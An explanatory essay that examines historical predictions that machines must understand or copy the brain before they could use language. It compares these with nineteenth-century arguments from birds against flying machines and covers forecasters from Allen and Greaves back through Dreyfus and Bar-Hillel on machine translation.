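# Predictions that machines would have to reproduce the brain before they could use language, and how they fared

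## What the prediction claims and how to judge it

A brain-first forecast is a prediction that some machine ability is far off because people must first understand, or copy, the brain mechanism behind it. Researchers have made such forecasts about language and about thought in general for more than sixty years. Several scientists reasoned similarly in the late nineteenth century, when they looked at birds and concluded that heavy flying machines were impossible or far off.

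A clear modern case is "The Singularity Isn't Near", which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. The singularity is a supposed point at which ever-smarter machines surpass all human abilities, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2045. Allen and Greaves thought people would still be wondering in 2100 whether it was near, because the software would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. By 2023 programs that converse and translate in ordinary language were in daily use, though nobody had derived them from a scientific account of how people think. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users within a year of its launch (Brady, 2023, *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*), and by July 2026 OpenAI reported more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg,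 2026, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*).

The contrast is weaker evidence against Allen and Greaves than it first seems, because they were writing about machines that surpass people at everything, and neither 2045 nor 2100 has come. Language models do cast doubt on their premise that such software has to wait for the science.

### The argument in steps

Most brain-first forecasts are predictions that a machine will not have an ability, such as translating a novel, until it reproduces a mechanism that the human brain uses for it.

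1. A machine needs X in order to have C.
2. Nobody understands X, and nobody will for at least N years.
3. So no machine will have C for at least N years.

The conclusion follows if nobody can build X without understanding it, but the premises are doubtful. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a common argument in which a writer names some property of the brain, observes that engineers cannot reproduce it, and concludes that powerful AI is not near. He thinks the observation is almost no evidence for the conclusion, because evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even where a crude one would work. The brain would therefore look mysterious whether or not a simple machine could match it.

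A prediction that machines need some feature X of the brain, and that X will take a long time to reproduce, can fail on either premise. The machine may not need X. According to the flight analogy, machines may think without copying brains, just as aircraft fly without flapping, though aircraft burn far more energy than birds do. Or X may be necessary but come quickly. Late-nineteenth-century observers did not know how birds steered without crashing, and Kokotajlo suspects that a sceptic in 1895 could have built a plausible case on that puzzle. Flight control turned out to be easier than the sceptic would have supposed. Both premises fail when researchers work out the mechanism early and the successful machine does without it anyway.

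The order of events helps to show which premise was wrong. If a machine gains the ability before anyone understands X, building it did not require understanding X. If scientists understand X first and the machine follows, the error was in N.

Kokotajlo also says that a sound version of the argument would have to show that X is probably necessary, and that engineers would not find it fairly soon after their systems had the size and training time of a human brain. Modest doubts about each claim add up. If a forecaster is 80 per cent sure of each and the doubts are independent, they can be only 64 per cent sure of both (0.8 × 0.8). The argument then supports a late date with 64 per cent confidence, and any further confidence has to come from other obstacles. Refuting a premise removes one reason for thinking C is far off, but does not show that C is near.

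Forecasters have usually given little support for N. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, criticizes Allen and Greaves for this. They gave qualitative reasons for thinking that brain science moves slowly and has far to go, but it is hard to conclude from those reasons that it will not get there by a particular year.

### Understanding, copying and matching

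The phrase "machines will need the brain" can mean three different things. The first is that people must understand the brain well enough to explain how its workings produce the ability to use language. The second is that the machine must copy the brain's mechanisms, whether or not anyone can explain them. The third is that the machine must match the brain's amount of computation. Any of these could be true without the others.

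Whole brain emulation, a proposal to scan a particular brain in detail and run a software model of it, would copy a brain without requiring anyone to understand it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish emulation, which reproduces a system's internal workings, from simulation, which reproduces its outward results. They argue that the builder of an emulation would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change, but would not need to know why a patch of cortex is organised as it is. On this view, people might acquire the whole database without knowing how it gives rise to intelligence.

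In a passage that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, Allen and Greaves wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one must also know how everything functions together. Sandberg and Bostrom's database includes rules of interaction as well as anatomy, so the disagreement is over whether local rules are enough. That remains untested because no one has emulated a human brain.

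The claim about quantity has its own literature, which uses biological anchors. These are quantities from biology, such as the brain's computation, that forecasters use to estimate when machines will reach an ability. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and tried four methods of estimating how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does. The estimates are in FLOP/s, where one FLOP/s is one arithmetic operation per second on numbers in a format similar to scientific notation.

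Carlsmith's preferred method counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

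These figures are uncertain because neurons do not do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, and every estimate has to translate their activity into those terms. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty but still adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not how few would do. A forecaster who claims that machines *must* match the brain's quantity of computation therefore needs a further argument.

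The quantity claim also tends to push predicted dates earlier, because chip makers can reach a given number of operations without learning anything about cognition. In 2020, a $10,000 graphics processor could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would, on paper, have reached Carlsmith's figure. The roboticist Hans Moravec and, after him, Kurzweil used similar hardware comparisons to support their forecasts, though both recognised that software was a separate problem. Someone who says the brain is the benchmark may therefore be an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which claim they mean.

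### Basic concepts

Carlsmith's proviso about software matters because engineers did not write the rules today's programs use to handle language. They trained the programs on examples. Carlsmith says training turns computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to code directly.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its output. The design descends from simplified models of nerve cells, and people who think the brain matters can fairly point to this one loose resemblance, but it leaves out most of what goes on inside a real cell.

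A network's parameters are its adjustable connection strengths. They usually start out random, so the network's output is nonsense at first. The same network can do quite different things with different parameters. People can rarely tell what a single parameter means, which is why engineers can have a working program without an explanation of how it works.

Backpropagation is the method that works out how each parameter should change to reduce the network's error. It starts from the difference between the network's output and the right answer, and applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network. The result, for each parameter *w*, is the slope of the error *E* with respect to *w*. Training then moves every parameter a small step downhill:

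*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*E*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. A friend of Kokotajlo's, whose objection he reproduces, offered this as a reason to doubt that neural networks are on the right track. The brain seems to use something closer to Hebbian learning, in which connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. The friend was not certain, and vaguely remembered a paper arguing that the brain does something similar to backpropagation after all.

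A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. After "she boiled the kettle and made a cup of", a good model gives "tea" a high probability and "gravel" almost none. The model is trained on ordinary text, where the next word on the page is the right answer, and the procedure makes no reference to the brain. If the model gave that word probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred.

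Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Training takes far more computation than a single use because it involves running the system many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for thirty years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds, would perform about 10²⁴ operations. Kokotajlo treats a milestone of this sort, a network as large as the brain trained for as long as a human lifetime, as a reasonable anchor for forecasts.

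### Three tests for a forecast

These forecasts can be judged by whether the forecaster gave a date, made a claim about language rather than intelligence in general, and offered biology as the reason. Some of the best-known forecasts meet only one or two of these criteria, which limits what their failure can prove.

The date matters because a forecast without one can never turn out wrong. A timeline, meaning a forecast of when machines will reach a stated ability, may name a year or spread probabilities over many years. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which "high-level machine intelligence" would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. A spread like that is harder to refute than a single year. Where events do settle the matter, a forecast was an underestimate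 of progress if it put an ability later than it came or gave it too low a probability, and an overestimate if it did the reverse.

The date of a forecast can shift by decades depending on whether it concerns language or general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares two answers from one survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Müller and Bostrom thought that high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, would very likely also pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human through typed conversation. But a machine could pass the test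 without having high-level machine intelligence. A person could therefore expect general intelligence in 2100 and fluent conversation in 2023 without contradiction, so Allen and Greaves's forecast meets the criteria for date and biology but not for language.

A forecast counts as brain-first only if it rests on a claim about biology, and this is the test that careless retellings most often skip. People have been pessimistic about AI for many other reasons, including slow hardware and the difficulty of writing down common sense, and a late date based on those reasons is not a brain-first forecast. When Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which research approaches would contribute most to AI, some 48 per cent chose cognitive science and 42 per cent chose algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience. These choices showed no relevant correlation with the dates people gave.

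An older poll shows the same gap. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference held fifty years after the Dartmouth meeting that launched the field, polled their audience. Asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, 45 of 89 voters chose a hundred years or more, or never. Asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 100 of 123 chose more than fifty years, or never. Different numbers of people voted on the two questions, and the one about machines set a higher bar. Still, about half doubted that brain science would be ready within fifty years, while four in five doubted that machines would be, so ignorance of the brain can hardly have been the only reason for doubting the machines. The poll is dated and does not concern language, and the organisers did not ask voters for their reasons.

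Those votes are valuable evidence because the devices recorded them on the day. Recollections years later are weaker evidence, since people who know the outcome tend to remember a vague doubt as a firm forecast. Later written accounts can also be wrong. *Existential risk from AI*, an online page that maps arguments on the subject, dates Allen and Greaves's article to 2021, ten years late. A reader who trusted that date would think they wrote after the first very large language models appeared and dismissed them.

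Müller and Bostrom defined machine intelligence by what a system can do, partly because the term "human-level intelligence" provoked resistance. Anyone can check a claim about what a system can do against events, but no number of good translations will settle whether a language model understands what it writes or is conscious. Many critics have made both kinds of claim at once, arguing that a machine without real understanding would never translate well. Their forecast about translation can be judged without settling whether machines understand.

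## 1888 to 1903: forecasts about flight drawn from birds

Some scientists used birds to argue that flying machines would fail. They published their arguments and were proved wrong within fifteen years, so readers can see which step was mistaken. They thought a machine would need muscle, or an engine as good as muscle, and one of them thought it would also need a brain.

The idea was already old. *Flying*, an article *Scientific American* printed in May 1853, proposed measuring how much strength birds use to fly for each pound they weigh, and holding every design for a flying ship to that ratio. It predicted that a machine with less power for its weight than a bird would inevitably fail. But the ratio shows only how much power is enough for a bird, and a machine built differently might need less.

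### LeConte's fifty-pound limit

Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, turned the comparison with birds into what he regarded as a proof. He published it as "The Problem of a Flying-Machine" in *Popular Science Monthly* in November 1888.

1. An animal's strength grows with the cross-section of its muscles, and so with the square of its length, while its weight grows with the cube.
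2. Flying therefore gets harder with size, and at some size it becomes impossible. The largest flying birds stop near fifty pounds, so that is about where the limit lies.
3. No machine that people can build will do more for its weight than an animal's body does.
4. So no machine much heavier than fifty pounds will fly. One with an engine, fuel and a person aboard would weigh several hundred, and a useful flying machine is impossible.

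A fifty-pound bird with the same shape as a one-pound bird is about 3.7 times as long (the cube root of 50), and its muscles have about 13.6 times the cross-section. It therefore has to lift fifty times the weight with less than fourteen times the strength.

That much is sound, and engineers still use the rule. The second step rests on living birds, which are a poor sample. Palaeontologists now think that the largest pterosaurs, flying reptiles that died out with the dinosaurs, weighed several hundred pounds. The third step matters most, because without it a limit on animals would not imply a limit on machines, and LeConte had no measurements to support that step.

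He withdrew the conclusion in 1894, in "New Lights on the Problem of Flying" in the same magazine, for three reasons. One was the work of Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had measured the forces on flat plates by whirling them through the air on the end of a long arm. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (1911), by Langley and Manly, gives the result that Langley announced in 1891. A plate 30 inches by 4.8, weighing 1.1 pounds, needed only 1/200 of a horsepower to stay in level flight at about 40 miles an hour. At that rate one horsepower would carry more than 200 pounds. The figure is for the plate alone, without an engine, body or pilot, and Langley added that practical flight would also depend on learning to take off, steady the machine and land.

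LeConte's second reason was that a bird's wing must both hold the bird up and drive it forward. A machine can divide these jobs between a fixed wing and a propeller, so it doesn't need a large beating wing. Later writers on machine thinking relied heavily on that division when they used the flight analogy. His third reason was that an animal burns its food slowly, at body temperature. An engine can burn fuel much faster and so get more power from each pound of machinery.

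Together these reasons refuted LeConte's third step, since a machine could use a better source of power than muscle and could fly with less power than a flapping animal. Unlike most forecasters in this history, LeConte changed his mind because of measurements alone, nine years before anybody flew.

### Newcomb and the law of the cube

The astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American scientists of his day, returned to the square-cube argument after LeConte had dropped his conclusion. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), published in *McClure's Magazine*, Newcomb compared two flying machines of the same design, one with twice the length, width and thickness of the other. The larger machine would have eight times the weight but only four times the wing surface, and he reckoned that its engine would have more than four times the power but less than eight. He concluded that smaller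 machines had a better chance of flying. He predicted that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that a machine able to carry a man would have to wait for a new metal or a new force.

His figures for weight and area are right, but they leave out speed. The lift on a wing follows the rule

*L* = *c* · *S* · *V*²

where *S* is the wing's area, *V* is its speed through the air, and *c* stands for everything that depends on the air and on the wing's shape and tilt. In Newcomb's larger machine each square foot of wing has to hold up twice the weight. It can do so if *V*² doubles, which means flying √2, or about 1.41, times as fast.

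At the same tilt, drag is a fixed fraction of weight, and power is drag multiplied by speed, so the power needed per pound rises by the same factor as the speed, 1.41. The larger machine therefore needs 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3, times the power of the small one. By Newcomb's own estimate, its engine supplies four to eight times as much, so it falls short by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8.

| Length | Weight | Wing area | Speed needed | Power needed per pound |
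|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Larger machines need more power for their weight, but a good enough engine can supply it, and the table sets no size at which flight becomes impossible. How large a machine can fly depends on the engine's weight per horsepower, which was falling fast. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders, gave the figures when he introduced a lecture by Wilbur Wright, printed as Wright (1901), *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. Fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901 steam engines weighed 10, and petrol engines 12.5 to 15. By the rule in the table, a sixfold gain in power per pound would allow a machine 36 times as long.

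Newcomb was right to raise the separate problem of strength. If a builder doubles every dimension of a machine, its parts carry eight times the load on four times the cross-section. But his law covers only exact scaled copies. The inventor Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer can change the model instead of enlarging it, and Newcomb agreed. Chanute had already done something of the sort by bracing two wings, one above the other, like the truss of a bridge.

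Newcomb's wish for a new metal also looks odd. He wanted a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. Such a sheet has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, so its density could be at most 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre. Aluminium's density is only slightly higher, at 2.7. A thin sheet of aluminium is not as stiff as a board, but the first aircraft builders got stiffness from ribs, struts and wires, with cloth stretched between them.

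Newcomb returned to the subject in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, and later merged the two articles in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. There he granted that a flat surface with even a slight tilt would bear any weight if it moved fast enough, and that a plane ten feet square could carry a man at no more than a few hundred feet a second. He then asked how the pilot would stop, since a machine that slows down begins to fall. By the same rule, a larger wing can carry the same weight at a lower speed, which answers his objection. The machine that flew eight weeks after the *Independent* article moved through the air at a little over 45 feet a second. Because it was heading into a strong wind, it passed over the ground at about ten.

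The book also contains the closest thing in this episode to a brain-first forecast. Newcomb wrote that a bird is a complete flying machine, and that its brain and nervous system are necessary parts of it. Since nobody could give a machine a brain, he argued, a man would have to go along to supply one, and the man's 150 pounds of dead weight might prove an insurmountable obstacle. He added that nobody could give a machine muscles either, and he saw no sign of a mechanism that would expand and contract as muscle does. A brain was necessary at first, and the Wrights supplied it by lying on the wing as pilots, but they never needed artificial muscle. Automatic pilots later removed the need for a human brain as well.

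Newcomb considered it as good as demonstrated that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" would make a practicable machine for flying long distances, though retellings often shorten this to a flat denial that people would ever fly. The Wrights' longest flight of 1903 covered 852 feet, which does not refute his claim. Their 24-mile flight in October 1905 went a good way towards refuting it, because the machine was made of wood, cloth and wire and had a petrol engine, all of which were known in 1903. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in July 1909, two weeks after Newcomb died.

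Some of the evidence against him predated his first article. Langley had flown a steam-driven model weighing about 25 pounds in May 1896, and in the same decade the inventor Hiram Maxim had built an 8,000-pound machine that lifted itself off the ground.

### The million years

The most quoted forecast appeared in the autumn of 1903, between Langley's two failed public attempts to launch a full-sized flying machine from a houseboat on the Potomac River. On the first attempt, on 7 October, the machine slid off the end of its track and into the water with his assistant Charles Manly aboard. Two days later *The New York Times* ran an unsigned editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, that estimated how long success would take.

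The writer guessed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years of evolution to become a good flyer, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. From this the writer estimated that mathematicians and mechanics would need one million to ten million years to produce a machine that really flies, a thousand times as long as the birds. The editorial contains no argument for the factor of a thousand. The nearest thing to one is the remark that living matter helps its own development by effort, since a bird that needs to fly keeps trying until it can, while a machine only obeys natural laws.

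Every part of this argument is weak. Its starting figures are far too short, because flight took millions of years to evolve. Biologists explain wings by natural selection, which does not depend on birds trying to fly. The time evolution took is also a poor reason to expect people to take longer, because engineers change designs on purpose and can discard a bad one the same day.

The writer was partly joking, and hedged with "it might be assumed". The first flight came 69 days after the editorial (Funnell, 2025, *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*). The newspaper's later advice to Langley was serious. After his machine failed again on 8 December, an editorial published a week before the Wrights flew urged him to stop wasting his time and money on airships (quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky*, 2011).

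Two other quotations usually appear alongside this one. Lists of bad predictions quote the physicist Lord Kelvin as declaring in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but they seldom give a source. Kelvin did write, in a letter of December 1896 declining to join the Aeronautical Society, that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He gave no date for flight and no argument from birds, so the letter shows only that an eminent physicist was a sceptic. The other quotation comes from Wilbur Wright, who told a Paris audience in 1908 that in 1901 he had said to his brother that man would not fly for fifty years. This is a recollection, but it fits what the brothers wrote elsewhere about that discouraging season. His pessimism came from bad data about air pressure and had nothing to do with muscle.

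### What the Wright brothers took from birds

Inventors had been copying the flapping wing for centuries. The Marquis de Bacqueville tried to fly across the Seine in 1742 with wings on his hands and feet, and broke his leg on a washerwomen's barge. Jacob Degen, a Viennese clockmaker, became famous across Europe around 1809 for rising into the air on beating wings, but a small balloon carried part of his weight. Vincent de Groof cut himself loose from a balloon over London in 1874, but his wings folded upwards and he fell to his death. The problem with all muscle-powered designs was that the wings a man can beat quickly are too small to hold him up, and he can't beat ones that are large enough. LeConte's rule is a good argument against this kind of machine. People still went on building flapping machines, and Ingenium's *Sorry, but no, the Wright brothers did not really invent the airplane*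 includes a two-seater, the Chicago Bird, that a contractor named William Horgan completed in the winter of 1902 to 1903.

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, had encountered the law of the cube as boys. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they describe a toy helicopter, driven by rubber bands, that their father brought home in 1878. They built copies of it, and the larger the copy, the worse it flew. They later attributed this to a machine twice as long needing eight times the power. The calculation above gives about 11.3 times, because the air also has to move faster.

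In September 1901, the month of Newcomb's first article, Wilbur Wright gave the Western Society of Engineers a very different account of the obstacles to flight. He said people already knew how to build wings that would carry an engine and a pilot, and engines light enough to drive them, but had not solved the problem of balancing and steering. Flapping is a very small part of a bird's work, he said, though people watching suppose it is all the bird has to do. Its skill at balance is so complete that they don't notice it. Wright thought the age of flying machines would arrive once people had mastered balance.

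The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal balanced by shifting his body, and he died in a fall in 1896. The Wrights estimated that he had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. They also thought his method would fail in large machines, because gusts push harder on a bigger wing while the pilot's weight stays the same. They chose instead to twist the wings, so that one end met the air at a steeper angle and lifted more than the other. Wilbur had written to Chanute in May 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover from gusts by twisting their wingtips. Orville wrote in 1941 that he could think of nothing the brothers had first learned from birds, but Wilbur's letter is better evidence because he wrote it while they were designing their first glider.

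Even so, the Wright brothers got little more than a hint from birds. When they twisted the wings in free flight, the raised side met more resistance, slowed down and sank, and the machine turned the opposite way from what they expected. They fixed this with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting.

Their other difficulty was the published tables of air pressure. The glider of 1901 lifted far less than they had calculated from the tables, and the brothers decided to trust only their own measurements. They built two testing devices, used them in a small wind tunnel, and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at every 2.5 degrees from 0 to 45. They found that a square plate gave more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45, which contradicted all their predecessors. To test this, they made a weather vane that would swing away from the wind if they were right, and it did. In the autumn of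 1902 they made nearly a thousand glides on a machine designed from the new tables.

The Wright brothers had hoped to borrow a theory of the propeller from marine engineers, but after a century of use the engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers worked out their own theory, treating a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral. Their first pair turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third better than Maxim's or Langley's. On a 12-horsepower engine, that is worth about two extra horsepower. To fly, the brothers had to understand how air pushes on a moving surface, but not how a bird's muscles and nerves work together.

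The engine was the least remarkable part of the Wrights' machine. They had asked manufacturers for eight horsepower in no more than 200 pounds, found no suitable offer, and built a motor in their own shop in six weeks. It gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and then settled at 12. At 200 pounds, it weighed nearly 17 pounds per horsepower, more than the petrol engines Chanute had described two years before. Manly's engine for Langley produced about 52 horsepower at roughly the same weight, or 4 pounds per horsepower.

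| | Langley's machine | Wrights' machine |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | about 52 horsepower | 12 horsepower |
| Engine weight | about 200 pounds | about 200 pounds |
| Engine weight per horsepower | about 4 pounds | about 17 pounds |
| Result in 1903 | fell into the Potomac twice | four flights, the longest 59 seconds |

LeConte in 1888 and Newcomb after him treated power and weight as the obstacle to flight, but the Wright brothers did not need an engine anywhere near as good as these sceptics supposed. In the last weeks of 1903 the Wrights flew with a modest engine, while Langley's machine failed with a far better one. The Wright machine weighed at least 750 pounds with its pilot, so each horsepower carried about 62 pounds, less than a third of the load in Langley's figure for a bare plate.

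The comparison is not quite fair to Langley, because his machine never flew long enough to show whether Manly could have controlled it. *Accidents to the Lebaudy and Langley Flying Machines*, a report from the time, says that on its second trial the machine darted upward, turned in a circle and plunged into the river. Langley and Manly blame launching accidents, and their book records that a French aviator flew nearly 500 feet in 1907 in a machine of essentially the same design. The Wrights thought this approach wasteful, because it put costly machinery on wings that nobody yet knew how to manage.

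The Wright brothers' first powered flight, on 17 December 1903, lasted 12 seconds. The fourth covered 852 feet over the ground against a wind of about 20 miles an hour, and five people watched. Over the next two years the brothers flew in a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton, beside a railway and an electric tramline, and the newspapers hardly mentioned these flights.

Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, attributes much of the press's disbelief to scientists such as Newcomb, whose articles few people read but editors saw. Kelly was the brothers' authorised biographer and had reason to be hard on the press. The Wrights said, more mildly, that reporters came twice in 1904, saw engine trouble both times, and lost confidence, and that many people did not know an aeroplane from an airship. Tram passengers called at the *Dayton Daily News* to ask why it had printed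 nothing about the flights. Dan Kumler, its city editor in those years, told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it."

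## 1950 to 1999: thinking machines, speech recognition and translation

Once aeroplanes were common, people on both sides of the argument about whether machines could think began to compare thinking with flying. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the typed-conversation test that now bears his name. The statistician I. J. Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), recalled that most scientists then denied that intelligent machinery was feasible, and that speakers at computing symposia kept saying that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to do. By 1962 programs could play draughts and prove simple theorems, and the remark was becoming less convincing.

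### The flight analogy in the 1960s

In his 1960 essay "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", Paul Armer, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, suggested that thinking machines might have to wait until people understood how the brain processes information, just as flight had to wait until people understood the laws of lift. He did not think machines had to match people at everything, because he treated intelligence as a continuum along which they could advance. Critics would name a human ability that computers lacked and conclude that computers could not think. Armer answered that a plane need not equal a bird in every respect for people to agree that it flies. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman reprinted the essay in their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*.

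Armer's analogy supports the claim that builders must first understand some principles, as the Wrights did, but not the claim that they must copy nature, since the flapping machines failed. Its weak step is the comparison between understanding lift and understanding the brain, because the laws of lift are not about birds. The equivalent for thinking would be a theory of information processing, which researchers might develop by experimenting with programs. Armer stated a condition but did not predict when anyone would meet it.

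In his Turing Award lecture, *Computers Then and Now*, Maurice Wilkes (1967) argued against copying animals when designing machines. Wilkes, who had built one of the first computers to store its own program, said that animals and machines are made of different materials and work on different principles. He added that engineers who took ideas from animals had usually gone wrong, as with the early flapping flying machines. He was discussing machines that assemble parts in factories, which he expected to look more like machine tools than like fingers and thumbs, and he did not apply the argument to thought or language.

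Good, the most optimistic of the four, believed that a brain-like structure might be necessary. He wrote that ordinary programming might not be enough, and that builders might need random-looking networks with many parts working at once. People would train such a machine as they bring up a baby, by showing it what to do, rewarding and correcting it, and later talking to it. In an early use of a biological anchor, he based his cost estimate on the human cortex, which has some ten thousand million neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. He added that the estimate might be too high, because electronic parts would soon run about a million times as fast as a neuron. He guessed that the whole development, including machines that design better machines, would come in 1978.

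That overestimated progress by decades. Good expected engineers to build the networks soon and then train them, without a finished science of the brain. He had argued in 1959 that people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decisions, and that training by reinforcement was likely to produce such decisions. Today's language models fit that description well. They also fit his description of what machines could do if their intelligence had a ceiling. He said they would still be "fantastically useful" for finding information, and would translate and write poetry quickly, though mostly without much inspiration.

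In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came closest to predicting that machines would have to reproduce the brain before they could use language. He argued that people process information in three ways that digital computers cannot. They are dimly aware of things at the edge of their attention, so a chess player can focus on the interesting part of the board without examining every move. They can tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental. They also tolerate ambiguity, making an idea only as precise as the situation requires.

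Dreyfus used the word "danger" in chess to explain the tolerance of ambiguity. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether its capture would expose a check, who is ahead and who is attacking. Some of those things also depend on which pieces are in danger. A programmer who defines the word crudely gets a program that plays badly, and one who tries to define it completely ends up in a loop. A human player avoids the problem because he never has to spell out the whole context.

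Dreyfus thought that everyday language was like this throughout. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and put the translation of natural languages, along with riddles and other open-ended tasks, in the one he considered closed to digital computers. Under the kinds of program suited to that area, he wrote "None". He thought progress there would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and the only existing example was the human brain, which people hardly understood. In the meantime he wanted people and computers to work together, with a mechanical dictionary assisting a human translator.

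Dreyfus set no date, but his claim was about language and was based on the brain. It proved wrong, because language models run on digital processors. Part of his diagnosis was more accurate. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer whose individual components do not carry out "simple, easily described functions", and which works by patterns and vague similarities. This fairly describes a neural network. Shannon and Dreyfus were thinking of new hardware, but engineers later simulated such networks on ordinary digital machines. Dreyfus was right that nobody would manage to write down definitions for everything that language leaves vague, but wrong to think that a digital computer could work only from such definitions.

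Hubert Dreyfus returned to the subject in 1988 with his brother Stuart. By then neural networks were attracting attention again, and the brothers treated them as a neglected alternative to written rules. But where the earlier demand had been to understand the brain, they suggested that a network might have to copy its size, architecture and initial connections to generalise as people do.

### Translation and the box in the pen

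Dreyfus considered machine translation the plainest failure in the field. Five American government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on it in ten years. Hopes had risen in January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University held a demonstration in New York of a computer translating Russian sentences into English. According to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the system used only 250 words and six rules of grammar, but the demonstration led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

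The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, tried to show that computers could not translate well without human help. In his example, little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers see at once that "pen" means a children's enclosure rather than a writing tool, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. A translator into French has to make the same choice, between *parc* and *stylo*. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make it, except by some arbitrary trick that would break down on the next example.

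In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their own knowledge to the page, but a computer could take in a whole book and still lack the knowledge it needed. His colleagues usually asked why engineers should not put that knowledge into the machine. He replied that they would have to supply a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, which he thought "utterly chimerical", because what people know is in a sense infinite. For example, someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do the same in ordinary circumstances.

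Bar-Hillel was far too pessimistic about machine translation, but the obstacle he described was that machines lacked knowledge of the world, such as the sizes of things. He never suggested that people must first find out how the brain stores that knowledge.

Bar-Hillel allowed that such sentences might be rare in scientific writing, and that a whole article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes turned up, he argued, a service promising the quality of a human translator would need a human editor. He also warned against mistaking early progress for most of the work. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program narrows the choice to four uncertain words with three renderings each, only 3⁴ = 81 versions remain, and the job looks nearly done. Bar-Hillel thought that the last fifth of the work would take many times the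 effort of the first four-fifths, and that a few per cent would always remain out of reach. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that he and a growing minority were quite certain that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of a qualified human translator's work, even on scientific texts.

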